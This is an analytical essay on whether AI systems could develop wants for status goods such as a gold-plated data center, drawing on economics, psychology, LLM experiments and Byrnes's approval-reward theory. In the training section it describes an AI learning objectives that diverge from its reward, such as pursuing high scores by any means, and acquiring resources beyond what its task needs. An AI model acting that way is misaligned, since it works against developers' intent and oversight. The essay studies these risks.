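# Would AI systems want status goods? Gold-plated data centers and the origin of wants that are never satisfied

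## What it would mean for an AI to want a gold-plated data center

A status good is something people want for what it shows about its owner's standing, beyond its practical use. A luxury watch keeps time about as well as a cheap one, and its buyer pays most of the difference in price for the watch's effect on other people. People who already have plenty of status and possessions usually still want more of both. It is an open question in AI safety whether a capable AI system would develop such wants, and what in its training could cause them.

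A gold-plated data center makes a convenient example. Data centers are the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, so an AI has an obvious use for one. Gold plating on the walls raises the price and adds no computing at all. Suppose an AI in charge of a construction budget pays for the gold anyway. What does it want? ("Want" here means a stable tendency to choose something and to give up other things for it. Whether the AI feels anything is a separate matter.)

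### Four wants behind one purchase

The most mundane possibility is that the AI wants computing power, not status, and the gold is incidental. Electronics makers put thin layers of gold on connectors because it resists corrosion, and an AI might buy gold for the same reason. It might also buy a building with a gilded roof because no other suitable building was for sale.

The AI might instead want to impress someone. If investors or trading partners take a gilded building as evidence of wealth, they may offer its owner better terms. The AI's want would then be instrumental, meaning that it wants the gold only as a means to those terms and would stop wanting it once the terms stopped coming. Some people think the AI industry's leaders already build data centers, or at least announce them, to impress others. Prospect's *Why tech billionaires dream of servers in the sky*, a column from January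 2026, argues that data centers in space, however impractical, matter "as a signal" that the industry has no patience with worries about affordable electricity or drinkable water. This is a hostile columnist's guess at motives, but it shows how a building could be useful to its owner without computing anything well.

Or the AI might want gold for its own sake, as a terminal want. The standard examples of how odd such wants could be come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible. He wrote that an intelligent alien from a social species might well care about "reputation and appearance", but an artificial mind need not care about them at all. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025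 book on the dangers of superintelligence, similarly argues that AIs are unlikely to share human emotions and desires, even those that are useful in a human brain. An AI that simply liked gold would have a strange want of this kind, but it wouldn't be seeking status.

Finally, the AI might want a grander building than its rivals have. This is a positional want, a want for more than others have. One party's gain is another's loss, because two data centers can't both be the grandest. The economist John Maynard Keynes suspected that human wants of this sort have no limit.

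The gold is a status good only if the AI wants it to impress others or to outdo rivals. A purchase order would look the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires changing the circumstances and checking whether the AI still buys the gold. Three changes are the most informative.

| What the AI wants | If nobody saw the gold | If every rival had a gold one too | If the money could buy more chips |
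|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Builds, skips the gold | No difference | Buys the chips |
| A signal that brings benefits | Skips the gold | Pays only if going without would now look bad | Buys whichever brings in more |
| Gold for its own sake | Pays | Pays | Keeps the gold, unless chips would earn more gold later |
| A grander building than rivals | Pays if it wants to *be* ahead, not if it wants to be *known* to be ahead | Wants a grander one still | Keeps the gold, unless chips would buy a bigger lead later |

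The last column is the least reliable. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some means, such as resources, help with almost any final goal, so a patient AI of any of the four kinds might take the chips now and get the gold later. The choice is therefore informative only if the AI won't get to make another one.

### Running the test on language models

Researchers have tested versions of two of these questions on existing models. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) came close to the question about being seen. The researchers had the language model Gemma-3-27B play 50 residents of Los Angeles, each with a life story, some cash and access to a market for food, clothing, gadgets and accessories. In one version, the agents also went on a first date every simulated day. Each agent read a description of something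 its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex, and the two then chatted for 80 turns. The other version had only the market. Over five days, status goods made up about 35% of purchases with dating and 21% without, and about 31% of bids with dating and 12% without. The effect also appeared with brands the researchers had invented, so the fame of Rolex or Chanel in the model's training text can't fully explain it.

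Still, this test is weaker than it looks. Removing the dates removed the audience, but it also stopped the agents from seeing what others owned or hearing anyone talk about it. The second change matters because, in the researchers' own theory, agents copy what they have seen people like themselves value. An agent could therefore buy the handbag without any plan to impress. The setup also prompted each agent to consider what "a person like me" would do, so the purchases show how a model plays the part of Angelenos, which may be quite different from what it would buy for itself.

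A cleaner way to test for a positional want is to make a model give up something to stay ahead. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight language models choose how to split points with a peer. In one set of options, a model could gain 5 points while the peer gained 7, gain 4 while the peer gained 1, gain 2 while the peer lost 2, or lose 1 while the peer lost 6. A model that wants only points would take the first option, while one that wants only the biggest lead would take the last, which puts it 5 points ahead of the peer but leaves it with 6 fewer points than the first option would have. After the model chose, the researchers told it whether it was leading or trailing and let it revise its choice. They then showed it an assumed choice by the peer and let it revise again.

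In the experiment, some models gave up points of their own to cut a peer's advantage, while others went for the highest score regardless of how the peer did. Models mostly denied any such tendency when asked directly, yet several changed their choices once there was subtle competition, which is a good reason to trust choices over self-reports here. But the instructions presented the game as a 100-point evaluation and repeatedly gave the model its standing, so a model might reasonably have concluded that it was supposed to win. Wanting a lead for that reason is instrumental, so the experiment can detect a preference for being ahead but can't show that the preference is terminal.

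### How much is enough

The four wants also differ in whether anything would ever satisfy them, and here a little mathematics helps. Let *x* be how much of something the agent has and *u* the value it places on having that much. Four simple rules cover most of what matters:

- *u* = *x*. Every unit is worth as much as the one before.
- *u* = min(*x*, 1), the smaller of *x* and 1. The agent wants one unit, and anything beyond that is worth nothing to it.
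- *u* = 1 − e^(−*x*). Every unit adds something, but less than the one before.
- *u* = *x*/(*x* + *y*), where *y* is what a rival has. The agent cares about its share of the total.

The table gives the value of different holdings under each rule. The share rule appears twice, once for a rival that stays at one unit and once for a rival that always matches the agent.

| Holding *x* | *x* | min(*x*, 1) | 1 − e^(−*x*) | Share, rival stays at 1 | Share, rival keeps pace |
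|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.833 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.5 |

A want is satiable if some attainable amount satisfies it, or nearly satisfies it, so that more adds little or nothing. The rule min(*x*, 1) is a simple example. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's companion, uses the example of oxygen. A diver whose air runs out will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles canisters at home. The same page describes wealth and the acclaim of one's peers as "somewhat less satiable". A want is insatiable if more is always worth a substantial amount extra, however much the agent has, as with *u* = *x*.

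An agent can always want more and still have a bounded utility, meaning a measure of value that can never exceed some fixed ceiling. Under the third rule, for example, the value 1 − e^(−*x*) rises with every unit but never passes 1. An agent with ten units and this rule prefers eleven, but everything else in the universe put together is worth less than 0.00005 to it. It would therefore turn down almost any deal in which it had something to lose, though it would still take extra units if they were free and safe to take.

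Even a want with a definite stopping point can be impossible to satisfy fully. Bostrom described an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them to be surer that there are 32, with a smaller gain in confidence each time. It has a reason to keep going as long as it has no better use for its resources.

An agent's utility can also have no ceiling even though one more unit adds almost nothing. If its utility is ln(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of units it has, then at a million units one more adds only about a millionth. Doubling what it has adds about 0.69 at that scale and at every larger one. So whether the agent seems greedy depends a lot on whether someone offers it another unit or another million.

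The share rule is the one that fits a status contest. Economists use models with the same basic structure. In *NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed* (2025), a study of conspicuous consumption through digital collectibles, each buyer consumes one good that others can see and another that they can't, and part of the buyer's satisfaction depends on having more of the visible good than other people have. (The model also allows for a network effect, in which other people's purchases make the visible good *more* worth having. So not everything social about a good is a contest.)

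A wish for a larger share can be satisfied if the rival stands still, since 99 units against the rival's one already gives 0.99 out of a possible 1. But suppose the agent has 5 units to the rival's 1, a share of 0.833, and the rival responds by building up to 5. The agent's share falls to 0.5, although it has lost nothing, and it now needs 25 units to get back to 0.833. If the rival goes to 25, the agent needs 125. Between equals, a 10% edge always lifts the share from 0.5 to about 0.524, whether each owns one gilded building or a thousand. So a positional want can have a ceiling and still never run out, because no fixed amount of gold keeps it satisfied when the rival can keep building.

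### How training could produce a want

Developers don't write a value function like these into a language model. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the process into stages, and the first major one is pre-training. Developers run the network through a very large collection of examples, largely text that people wrote, and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answers slightly more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a "base model" that can continue almost any kind of text, including text by people who crave status goods such as a corner office.

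Post-training then turns the base model into something useful, partly through further training on chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Some scores come from human judgments of which answer is better, and others come from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right.

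The scoring rule is the reward function. What the trained system in fact pursues is its learned objective, and the two can come apart, because training only ever acts on behavior. Imagine that developers train an AI to plan data centers and have human reviewers score its proposals. The reviewers mean to reward good engineering, but they have a soft spot for handsome buildings, and the gilded designs score a bit higher. Several learned objectives would earn the same high scores:

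- planning good data centers, while humoring the reviewers' taste
- putting up impressive buildings
- getting high scores, by whatever means
- beating the other proposals, if reviewers graded them against each other

Training scores alone wouldn't be enough to tell these AIs apart. Later, with a real budget and no reviewers, an AI that had only been humoring its reviewers would stop buying gold, while one that had come to care about impressive buildings would keep buying it.

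Developers openly acknowledge that this can happen to them. Anthropic writes, in the document describing the character it wants its Claude models to have, that they may be "unintentionally trained to have mistaken beliefs or flawed values", through a flawed specification, flawed methods or both, and that a model might not be aware of it. In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude not to acquire resources or influence beyond what its current task needs. Gold-plating a data center would violate that request, but the request states what the company hopes the model will learn, and the model could still learn a different objective.

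Reward isn't the only thing that shapes the result, either. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. The model's behavior improved, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Perhaps models can also pick up less admirable habits from human writing and keep them through that stage, though these experiments didn't look for a taste for status. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, found that models form hierarchies among themselves only under specific conditions.

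An unintended want isn't necessarily dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that ends up wanting high scores for their own sake. If the AI doesn't care whether the scores affect anything else, its developers can just give it high scores. This is a cheaply satisfied preference, an unintended want that the developer could meet at little cost or risk. Wanting one gold-plated lobby might qualify, but wanting the grandest data center in the world while other AIs compete for the same title almost certainly wouldn't.

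There are three main views of where an AI's wants for status and possessions would come from, if it had them. The first is that they require a specific social reward, such as Approval Reward, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's name for a proposed innate human reward for being thought well of by people one likes or admires. The second is that wealth and standing are useful to almost any agent, so a capable AI would seek them as a means to its other goals. The third is that language models absorb these wants from the human writing they learn to predict. The views differ on which training objectives produce wants that can never be satisfied, whether one such want makes the whole agent insatiable, and whether developers can keep an AI's wants satisfiable with few resources.

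## Why human wants for status and possessions do not run out

All three views are modeled on human beings, so it matters whether people are insatiable. Many human wants have an obvious stopping point, and those that seem to have none are mostly wants for more than other people have or more than one had before.

### Needs that rise with the general level

Keynes distinguished absolute needs from relative needs in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others, but they feel relative needs only if satisfying them lifts them above their fellows. Keynes thought relative needs might well be insatiable, since "the higher the general level, the higher still are they". But he predicted that people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years, and he expected them to satisfy their absolute needs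 fairly soon and then turn to other things, perhaps working fifteen hours a week.

Living standards in Britain and the United States have risen roughly as Keynes forecast in 1930, but full-time workers still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. One explanation, which his biographer Robert Skidelsky discusses in *How Much Is Enough?*, is that competitive consumption keeps producing new wants. That is probably part of the reason, but people also work to pay for medicines and machines that didn't exist in 1930.

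Keynes also distinguished loving money as a means to "the enjoyments and realities of life" from loving it as a possession, which he called "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". The first want is instrumental and the second is terminal. He retold a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor comes to collect a bill of £2,000, hears that it will double if he waits another year, and decides to wait, as he has for years. If the tailor values every pound as much as the last, he never has a reason to stop waiting, and his debtor points out that he will go on until he dies. The tailor has no rival and no audience, so a want can be limitless without being about status.

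In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that rivalry is the main reason people accumulate wealth, although he allowed that comfort, security and power also play a part. He wrote that people get used to each new level of wealth, which then stops giving them noticeably more satisfaction than the old one did. They also compare themselves with others in their class. Those below its normal standard are chronically dissatisfied, and those who reach it strain to get further and further above it. Veblen concluded that no general increase in wealth could satisfy the desire for wealth, because everyone wants to outdo everyone else.

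Veblen also described how people might come to want gold plating for its own sake. Wealth earns esteem only if other people see evidence of it, and waste is good evidence. Once people are used to treating expense as a mark of honor, they start to find expensive things beautiful and cheap things ugly. For example, Veblen said that some beautiful flowers pass for weeds because they cost nothing. If he was right, the want for a status good can begin as instrumental and become terminal, so that the owner would keep the gold even if nobody else could see it. But Veblen was a satirist as well as an economist, and he based his account on observations, without measurements.

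In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers an extreme version of Keynes's question by imagining a "solved world" where no practical task requires human effort. Even there, people could keep striving because they want to outrank others, since machines couldn't build everyone the best palace.

### Paying to stay ahead

In a well-known survey question, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 a year while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. In one set of answers, 33% chose the smaller income. When every amount was four times as large, 48% did. This is what Keynes would have predicted for people whose absolute needs are already met. But the money is imaginary, and some respondents may doubt that $100,000 would buy a decent house among neighbors who earn twice as much, even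 though they were told to assume the same prices.

Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, studied status directly, meaning the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others. In their laboratory experiment, 226 students in groups of five filled in personality questionnaires and rated one another's status from made-up scores. The researchers then told each student the rating the group had supposedly given them, either 4 or 6 out of 7, and the other members' average rating, also either 4 or 6. Afterwards the students answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

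Students felt better when their own rating was high, and also when other people's ratings were low. Those in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than those in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth concluded that the students didn't care about absolute status at all, which seems too strong. A 6 on an unfamiliar scale means very little until you know what the others got, so the students may have used the comparison just to work out whether the group respected them. The most direct test compared students who alone had a 6 with students in groups where everyone did, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

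Their second study measured how much status people would give up for a higher rank. They asked 715 people recruited online to choose between two groups. In group A, the participant would have a status of 5 and everyone else would average 6. In group B, everyone else would average 4, and the participant's own status would be one of seven values, from 5 down to 3.33. Each participant saw only one of the seven values.

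The answers give a measure if we assume that a person with status *x*, among others who average *y*, values the situation at *x*/*y*^γ. Only the person's own status counts when γ is 0, and only its ratio to the others' average counts when γ is 1. Someone is indifferent between the groups when γ = ln(*x*/5)/ln(4/6), where *x* is their own status in group B. So a person who chooses B with a status of 4.5 there has a γ of at least 0.26.

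| Own status in B | γ at which A and B are equally good | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

Anderson and Hildreth estimated an average γ of 0.52, so relative and absolute status counted about equally. The answers in the top and bottom rows are odd. In the top row, B lowers everyone else's status without lowering the participant's own, yet a quarter of people turned it down. In the bottom row, B gives the participant less status and no better ratio to others, yet about a quarter chose it. People may differ enormously, or around half of them may have picked more or less at random, which would also produce these results. Removing that many random answers barely changes the average (to about 0.54), but the survey is poor evidence of how many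 people don't care about rank.

It also can't show that the want for rank is insatiable, because a person with a γ of 0.52 might be content once they were ahead.

### Does having more make people want more?

In two cross-national studies reported in *The more you have, the more you want?* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2020), people of higher social class expressed a greater desire for wealth and status. This could be because ambitious people are more likely to rise in class, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they changed how high participants believed their own class to be. Participants who felt upper-class wanted more wealth and status than those who felt lower-class.

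The researchers' explanation, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, is that well-off people are more likely to define themselves by what they have, which drives them to seek more. Well-off people also felt a greater threat to their identity when they risked losing their wealth, according to the University of Queensland (2019), where the researchers worked. In *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*, Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) concluded that having high status makes people want status more. Still, briefly making someone feel upper-class in an experiment is very different from making them rich, and people may say they want things they would not pay for.

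Other things besides having a lot strengthen these wants. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2023) links them to economic inequality, using experiments with 321 and 596 participants and data on 141,477 people in 73 countries or regions. *New psychology study links relationship insecurity to the pursuit of wealth* (Hedrih, 2026) describes six studies in which making people anxious about their relationships increased their desire for high-status cars and houses. Feeling low in status can have a similar effect. In studies by Aarti Ivanic and colleagues, described in Scientific American, people who felt that way offered to pay more than they needed to.

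Insecurity might explain much of why high and low status both increase the desire for more. *Economic Inequality Increases the Preference for Status Consumption* points out that people at the bottom worry about status because they want to climb, and people at the top worry because they could fall. If so, some wants that look insatiable are really wants for safety in a hierarchy where nobody can feel safe. A credible guarantee against falling would satisfy those wants better than more possessions would.

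The other main candidate explanation is habituation, or getting used to what one has. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Pride drives cycle of greed, according to new psychology study*, describes a series of studies in which greedy people felt proud when they acquired something new, but the pride faded quickly and they wanted more. Because these people were greedier than most, the results don't establish how fast the pride fades for everyone else.

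### Wants that do run out

Even surveys designed to detect rivalry find much less of it for some goods. According to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Solnick and Hemenway reported in 1998 that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time the least. In 2005 they found health and safety among the least positional. (A want can be non-positional and still have no limit. Someone might want to live forever without minding at all if the neighbors do too.)

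Some economists doubt that people care much about their relative position, even when it comes to income. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* attacks the survey evidence, arguing mainly that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, not relative income. Hypothetical questions about other people's salaries are weak evidence about human nature, but actual choices are also hard to interpret, because a person who takes a better-paid job gains both real and relative income.

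People also differ in how much they want status. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland concluded in a 2015 review, *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, that the desire is fundamental, and that people's well-being and health appear to depend on how much status others give them. *Be careful what you wish for*, a paper on how groups treat status seekers, notes that some people want status more than others do and work harder to get it. Its main finding is that groups give less status to people who seem to want it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who saw their own status as high had better psychological health, while people who aspired to higher status had worse.

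Researchers have long disputed whether well-being stops rising with income. Jebb, Tay, Diener and Oishi (2018) used Gallup polls of more than 1.7 million people around the world and estimated that people's evaluations of their lives stop improving at about $95,000 a year, and their day-to-day feelings at $60,000 to $75,000. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reached a different result. Kahneman had earlier found a plateau in day-to-day feelings and Killingsworth had not, so they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as a go-between. The data came from 33,391 working adults in the United States who had reported their feelings by phone at random moments. Happiness kept rising with income for most of them and leveled off, at around $100,000, only among the unhappiest fifth or so.

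Even so, the rise roughly followed the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain, and an extra thousand dollars went with a smaller gain at higher incomes. Both groups of researchers also measured how people feel, which is a poor guide to what they want. Someone can fight hard for a promotion that won't make them feel any better.

So we need to explain why people get used to what they have and why they care so much about what others have, rather than a general human greed.

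### Why evolution might build feelings that reset

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker proposed a single explanation for both. Their 2005 paper *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, a draft of an article published in 2007, treats evolution as if it were a designer choosing how happiness should depend on success.

The best route for a forager looking for fruit depends on what she can see that morning, so a fixed instruction to go to a particular tree would serve her badly. Evolution instead gives her a feeling that depends on how much fruit she brings home, and she takes the route with the highest expected feeling. Rayo and Becker add two limits. A finite brain can produce only so much pleasure or pain, so the feeling has a minimum and a maximum, which they set at 0 and 1. And the forager can't tell two routes apart if their expected feelings differ by no more than a small amount,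 ε.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In a lean valley, the better of two routes yields 10 baskets on average and the worse one 9. In a rich valley, they yield 50 and 49. Luck adds or subtracts a couple of baskets (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2), and ε is 0.05. The table gives the expected feeling from each route under three designs.

| How the feeling works | Lean valley, better / worse | Rich valley, better / worse |
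|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 baskets to 100 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.49 |
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 baskets | 0.50 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Jumps at what the better route yields on average | 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.50 / 0.31 |

The even scale fails in both valleys. Most of its range covers harvests that almost never happen, and a difference of 0.01 is too small for the forager to notice. The fixed jump at 10 baskets works well in the lean valley, but in the rich one she exceeds 10 baskets whichever way she goes. Only the moving jump lets her choose correctly in both. Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, the best design is a jump of this sort. As ε shrinks toward zero, the jump moves toward the harvest the forager should expect if she chooses as well as possible. If extreme feelings have drawbacks of their own, the jump softens into an S-shaped curve around a similar reference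 point.

With the moving jump, the forager who always takes the better route has an average feeling of 0.50 in both valleys, even though she has five times as much fruit in the rich one.

But how could a feeling track what is possible in a valley? It needs evidence, and the forager's own past is one source. If good conditions tend to last, yesterday's harvest is a good guide to today's, and in Rayo and Becker's simplest case she feels good only if she beats it. Other people are another source. If the weather helps or hurts everyone on the same day, their average harvest shows how good a day it was. When both kinds of evidence are useful, one version of the model gives this reference point:

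*reference today = own harvest yesterday + (peers' average today − peers' average yesterday)*

Say she gathered 10 baskets yesterday while her peers averaged 12, and today they average 15. She then needs 13 to feel good, because she compares her gain with theirs. This is milder than Veblen's picture, because she has got used to having two baskets fewer than her peers and only a wider gap would bother her.

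In this model, selection favors foragers only for how much fruit they gather themselves, and their neighbors' harvests matter only as evidence about the weather. Yet a forager still feels worse when her neighbors do well, and secretly spilling their fruit would make her feel better. A process that never rewarded being ahead can therefore produce something very like a positional want. Peer comparisons may also have evolved more directly, since Rayo and Becker note that they would follow immediately if relative success itself helped people reproduce.

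Rayo and Becker work out which design would be best, but real evolution can produce something worse, so their model doesn't show that human feelings did evolve this way. It also applies to people today only to the extent that they still have the feelings that suited hunter-gatherers. It does show that feelings that reset could be useful and needn't be a malfunction.

### What would have to carry over to an AI

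Greater intelligence does not produce the reset in this model. The forager already chooses as well as her perception allows, and the reset makes up for two limits on her feelings. She would not need it if either limit were removed. If she could notice any difference, however small, any feeling that rose with the harvest would rank her options correctly. If her feelings could be as strong as necessary, a steep enough fixed scale would also work. So a more discerning agent would, if anything, have less use for feelings that reset.

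For the human case to be good evidence about AI, then, something in an AI's training would have to do the work that evolution did here. It could be a selection process that favors systems with moving reference points, or a reward function that scores a system against its own past or its rivals, as in some experiments with simulated agents. It could also be a social reward such as Byrnes's Approval Reward. (A language model might instead copy the wants from human writing without having any of the machinery behind them.)

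Even a reward that resets wouldn't be enough by itself to give a language model wants that are never satisfied. The forager's feelings keep adjusting to changes in her luck throughout her life. A language model's reward function is typically no longer used once training ends, so the resetting would matter later only if the model had learned to pursue a goal that keeps moving.

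## The view that status wants need a specific social reward

Steven Byrnes thinks people want admiration because their brains reward it, much as their brains reward eating when they are hungry. If he is right, an AI would want status for its own sake only if something in its training rewarded admiration in a similar way. Without that, it might still gild a data center to impress lenders, but it would stop as soon as gold no longer impressed them.

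### Why the genes can't just ask for status

Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, divides the brain into two parts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). One part, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from experience. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. These circuits supply dozens of innate rewards, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good. They work roughly like the reward function used to train an AI.

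In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't simply put high status on the list because genes have no way to refer to it. Suppose an acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and the remark stings. You learned everything you know about Rita, politics and veiled insults during your own life. The genes couldn't specify in advance which neurons would store that knowledge, so they couldn't connect those neurons to a circuit for hurt feelings. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

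For the same reason, he doubts that people have an innate drive to lead or to imitate the successful, as some evolutionary psychologists suppose. *Social status part 2/2* describes such drives as "at the wrong level" to be plausible neuroscience. Evolution would have had to work with cruder signals. (AI developers have an advantage here. They can't easily point to the concept of status inside a neural network either, but they can reward something they measure, such as a place on a leaderboard.)

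### From a smile to a reward

Byrnes's proposal for the cruder signals runs as follows:

1. Innate detectors respond to rough signs of another person, such as a face or a voice. With experience, merely thinking about someone can set off the same signal.
2. The signal briefly turns attention away from your own bodily feelings. If your brain represents a feeling at that moment, it is probably the one the other person seems to have.
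3. A part of the brain that learned to recognize pleasure and displeasure in you now recognizes them in the other person. The innate circuits finally have something simple to work with.
4. One of those circuits turns the other person's apparent pleasure into a reward for you. The sign flips if you see the person as an enemy, and the reward is larger if the encounter feels important, which the body registers as a jump in alertness.

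The reward is roughly *f* × *a* × *p*, where *f* is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, *a* is how important the encounter feels, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems (negative if they seem displeased). With invented numbers, a slight smile (*p* = 0.3) from a friendly but intimidating boss (*a* = 2) gives a reward of 0.6, while delight (*p* = 1) from a friendly stranger (*a* = 0.2) gives only 0.2.

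So far this explains why people care about each other's happiness. Byrnes argues that the wish for admiration comes from the same circuit with nothing added. The circuit reacts most strongly when people look you in the eye, turn toward you or walk up and say hello, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. You therefore come to want them to be pleased *with you*. Byrnes uses separate names for the reward depending on who the other person is and what is on their mind:

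| | Thinking about something else | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you enjoy their pleasure | Approval Reward: you enjoy their being pleased with you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you enjoy annoying them |

He devoted *Social drives 1* (2025) to Sympathy Reward, which leads to compassion. Approval Reward is the one that matters for status.

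### From approval to pride

Approval Reward has some obvious effects. Praise from a friend feels good and blame feels bad, so people seek credit and avoid blame. They also seek prestige, in that they want others to like and admire them in general. And they pick up the norms of the people whose opinion matters to them, because following those norms earns approval.

Byrnes now thinks that how much someone's opinion of you matters to you depends on how important an encounter with them feels, provided you see them as a friend. He used to think it depended on how much you admire them. He reports that his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration "like a drug" but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolized him.

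In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes explains pride by arguing that the reward can also respond to an imagined audience. He thinks this happens to most people thousands of times a day, often without their noticing. For example, he thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually enjoys the saving because they feel proud of it, even though they seem to be putting up with something unpleasant for a later benefit. For the same reason, people follow norms when nobody is watching, and the desires they regard as truly their own are mostly ones their friends and idols would admire.

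In this account, what people take pride in depends on whom they admire and what they already like. It doesn't single out gold or any other status good. Byrnes describes two ways in which a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends and favorite celebrities might all think wine is wonderful, or Bob might already love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of being like them. An AI with Approval Reward could come to want a gold-plated data center in either way, but it might take just as much pride in a bare concrete one if the people it admired thought gold was vulgar.

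The theory is better at explaining why people want admiration than why they never get enough of it. Two people can both have the same friend's approval, so a want for approval isn't necessarily positional, and Approval Reward alone could leave a person content with a few admiring friends. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes raised the possibility that people who are used to admiration might get a reward only from more than the usual amount, which resembles the moving reference point in Rayo and Becker's model. In June 2026, he told readers not to bother with the post because his later work had superseded most of it.

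### Prestige and dominance

According to Cheng and colleagues (2010), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two kinds of status: prestige, which people gain through skill or expertise, and dominance, which they gain through intimidation. A rock star has prestige, while a boss you hate but obey because she can fire you has dominance. A later review by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, *Dominance in Humans*, describes growing evidence that dominance matters in people and works separately from prestige.

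Byrnes traces only prestige-seeking to Approval Reward. For dominance, he proposes a separate "drive to feel feared", with a similar circuit that responds to another person's fear or submission. This drive would have evolved because an animal whose rivals submit gets first pick of food and mates without a fight. Byrnes says he hasn't thought much about this part of the theory.

The distinction helps explain people who seem indifferent to others' feelings but still want high status. Byrnes thinks one common type of sociopath has very weak Approval Reward, while their drive to feel feared may be strong. They might also seek prestige for the invitations and favors that admired people get.

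An AI could likewise have one of these wants without the other. If its developers copied only Approval Reward, it might want a building that people admire but not care whether anyone fears the building's owner. It might still intimidate people if that helped it get something else.

### How strong is the case for an innate reward?

Byrnes offers several reasons to think that people are born with a reward for approval. Children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Adults would be more excited to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of them than that an obscure bureaucrat does, even if the bureaucrat could do much more for them. The desire seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a lot between people, as hunger and sensitivity to pain do. Sociopaths often win favors by making others pity them, which Byrnes thinks most people avoid because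 being pitied is the opposite of being admired.

The main alternative is that everyone learns to seek status because it reliably leads to other good things. The desire's presence in every culture doesn't show which view is right, since people everywhere would learn the same thing. The Tom Hanks example is better evidence, but a habit that is usually rewarded can persist in cases where it isn't. Byrnes replies that the brain sustains a behavior only if a reward tends to follow within a second or so, or if the person is consciously pursuing a further goal. That would rule out seeking admiration purely out of habit, but it relies on his own account of how brains learn, so someone who doubts that account has little reason to accept the reply.

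The brain circuits are more speculative still, and nobody has identified them. Byrnes says his confidence falls as his argument goes on, and he calls his proposed circuits "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the cells that track friends and enemies are in the hypothalamus, but he doesn't know where in it. Animal studies provide only a little support. In one experiment he cites, rats freed other rats from restraints only if they felt friendly toward them. But he points out that a rat might do this because it finds the happy squeaks of other rats rewarding, which wouldn't require anything as complicated as the circuit he proposes.

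Still, the claim about AI requires only that people want admiration for its own sake because something rewards them for it directly, and that most AI training contains no equivalent. It doesn't depend on where the cells are.

### Getting the benefits without the want

A sufficiently clever AI could seek admiration because it is useful without coming to love it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about curiosity in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*. Any capable agent needs to investigate things it doesn't understand. Humans do this partly because they enjoy it, but an agent could instead estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and seek it when the estimate justifies the effort.

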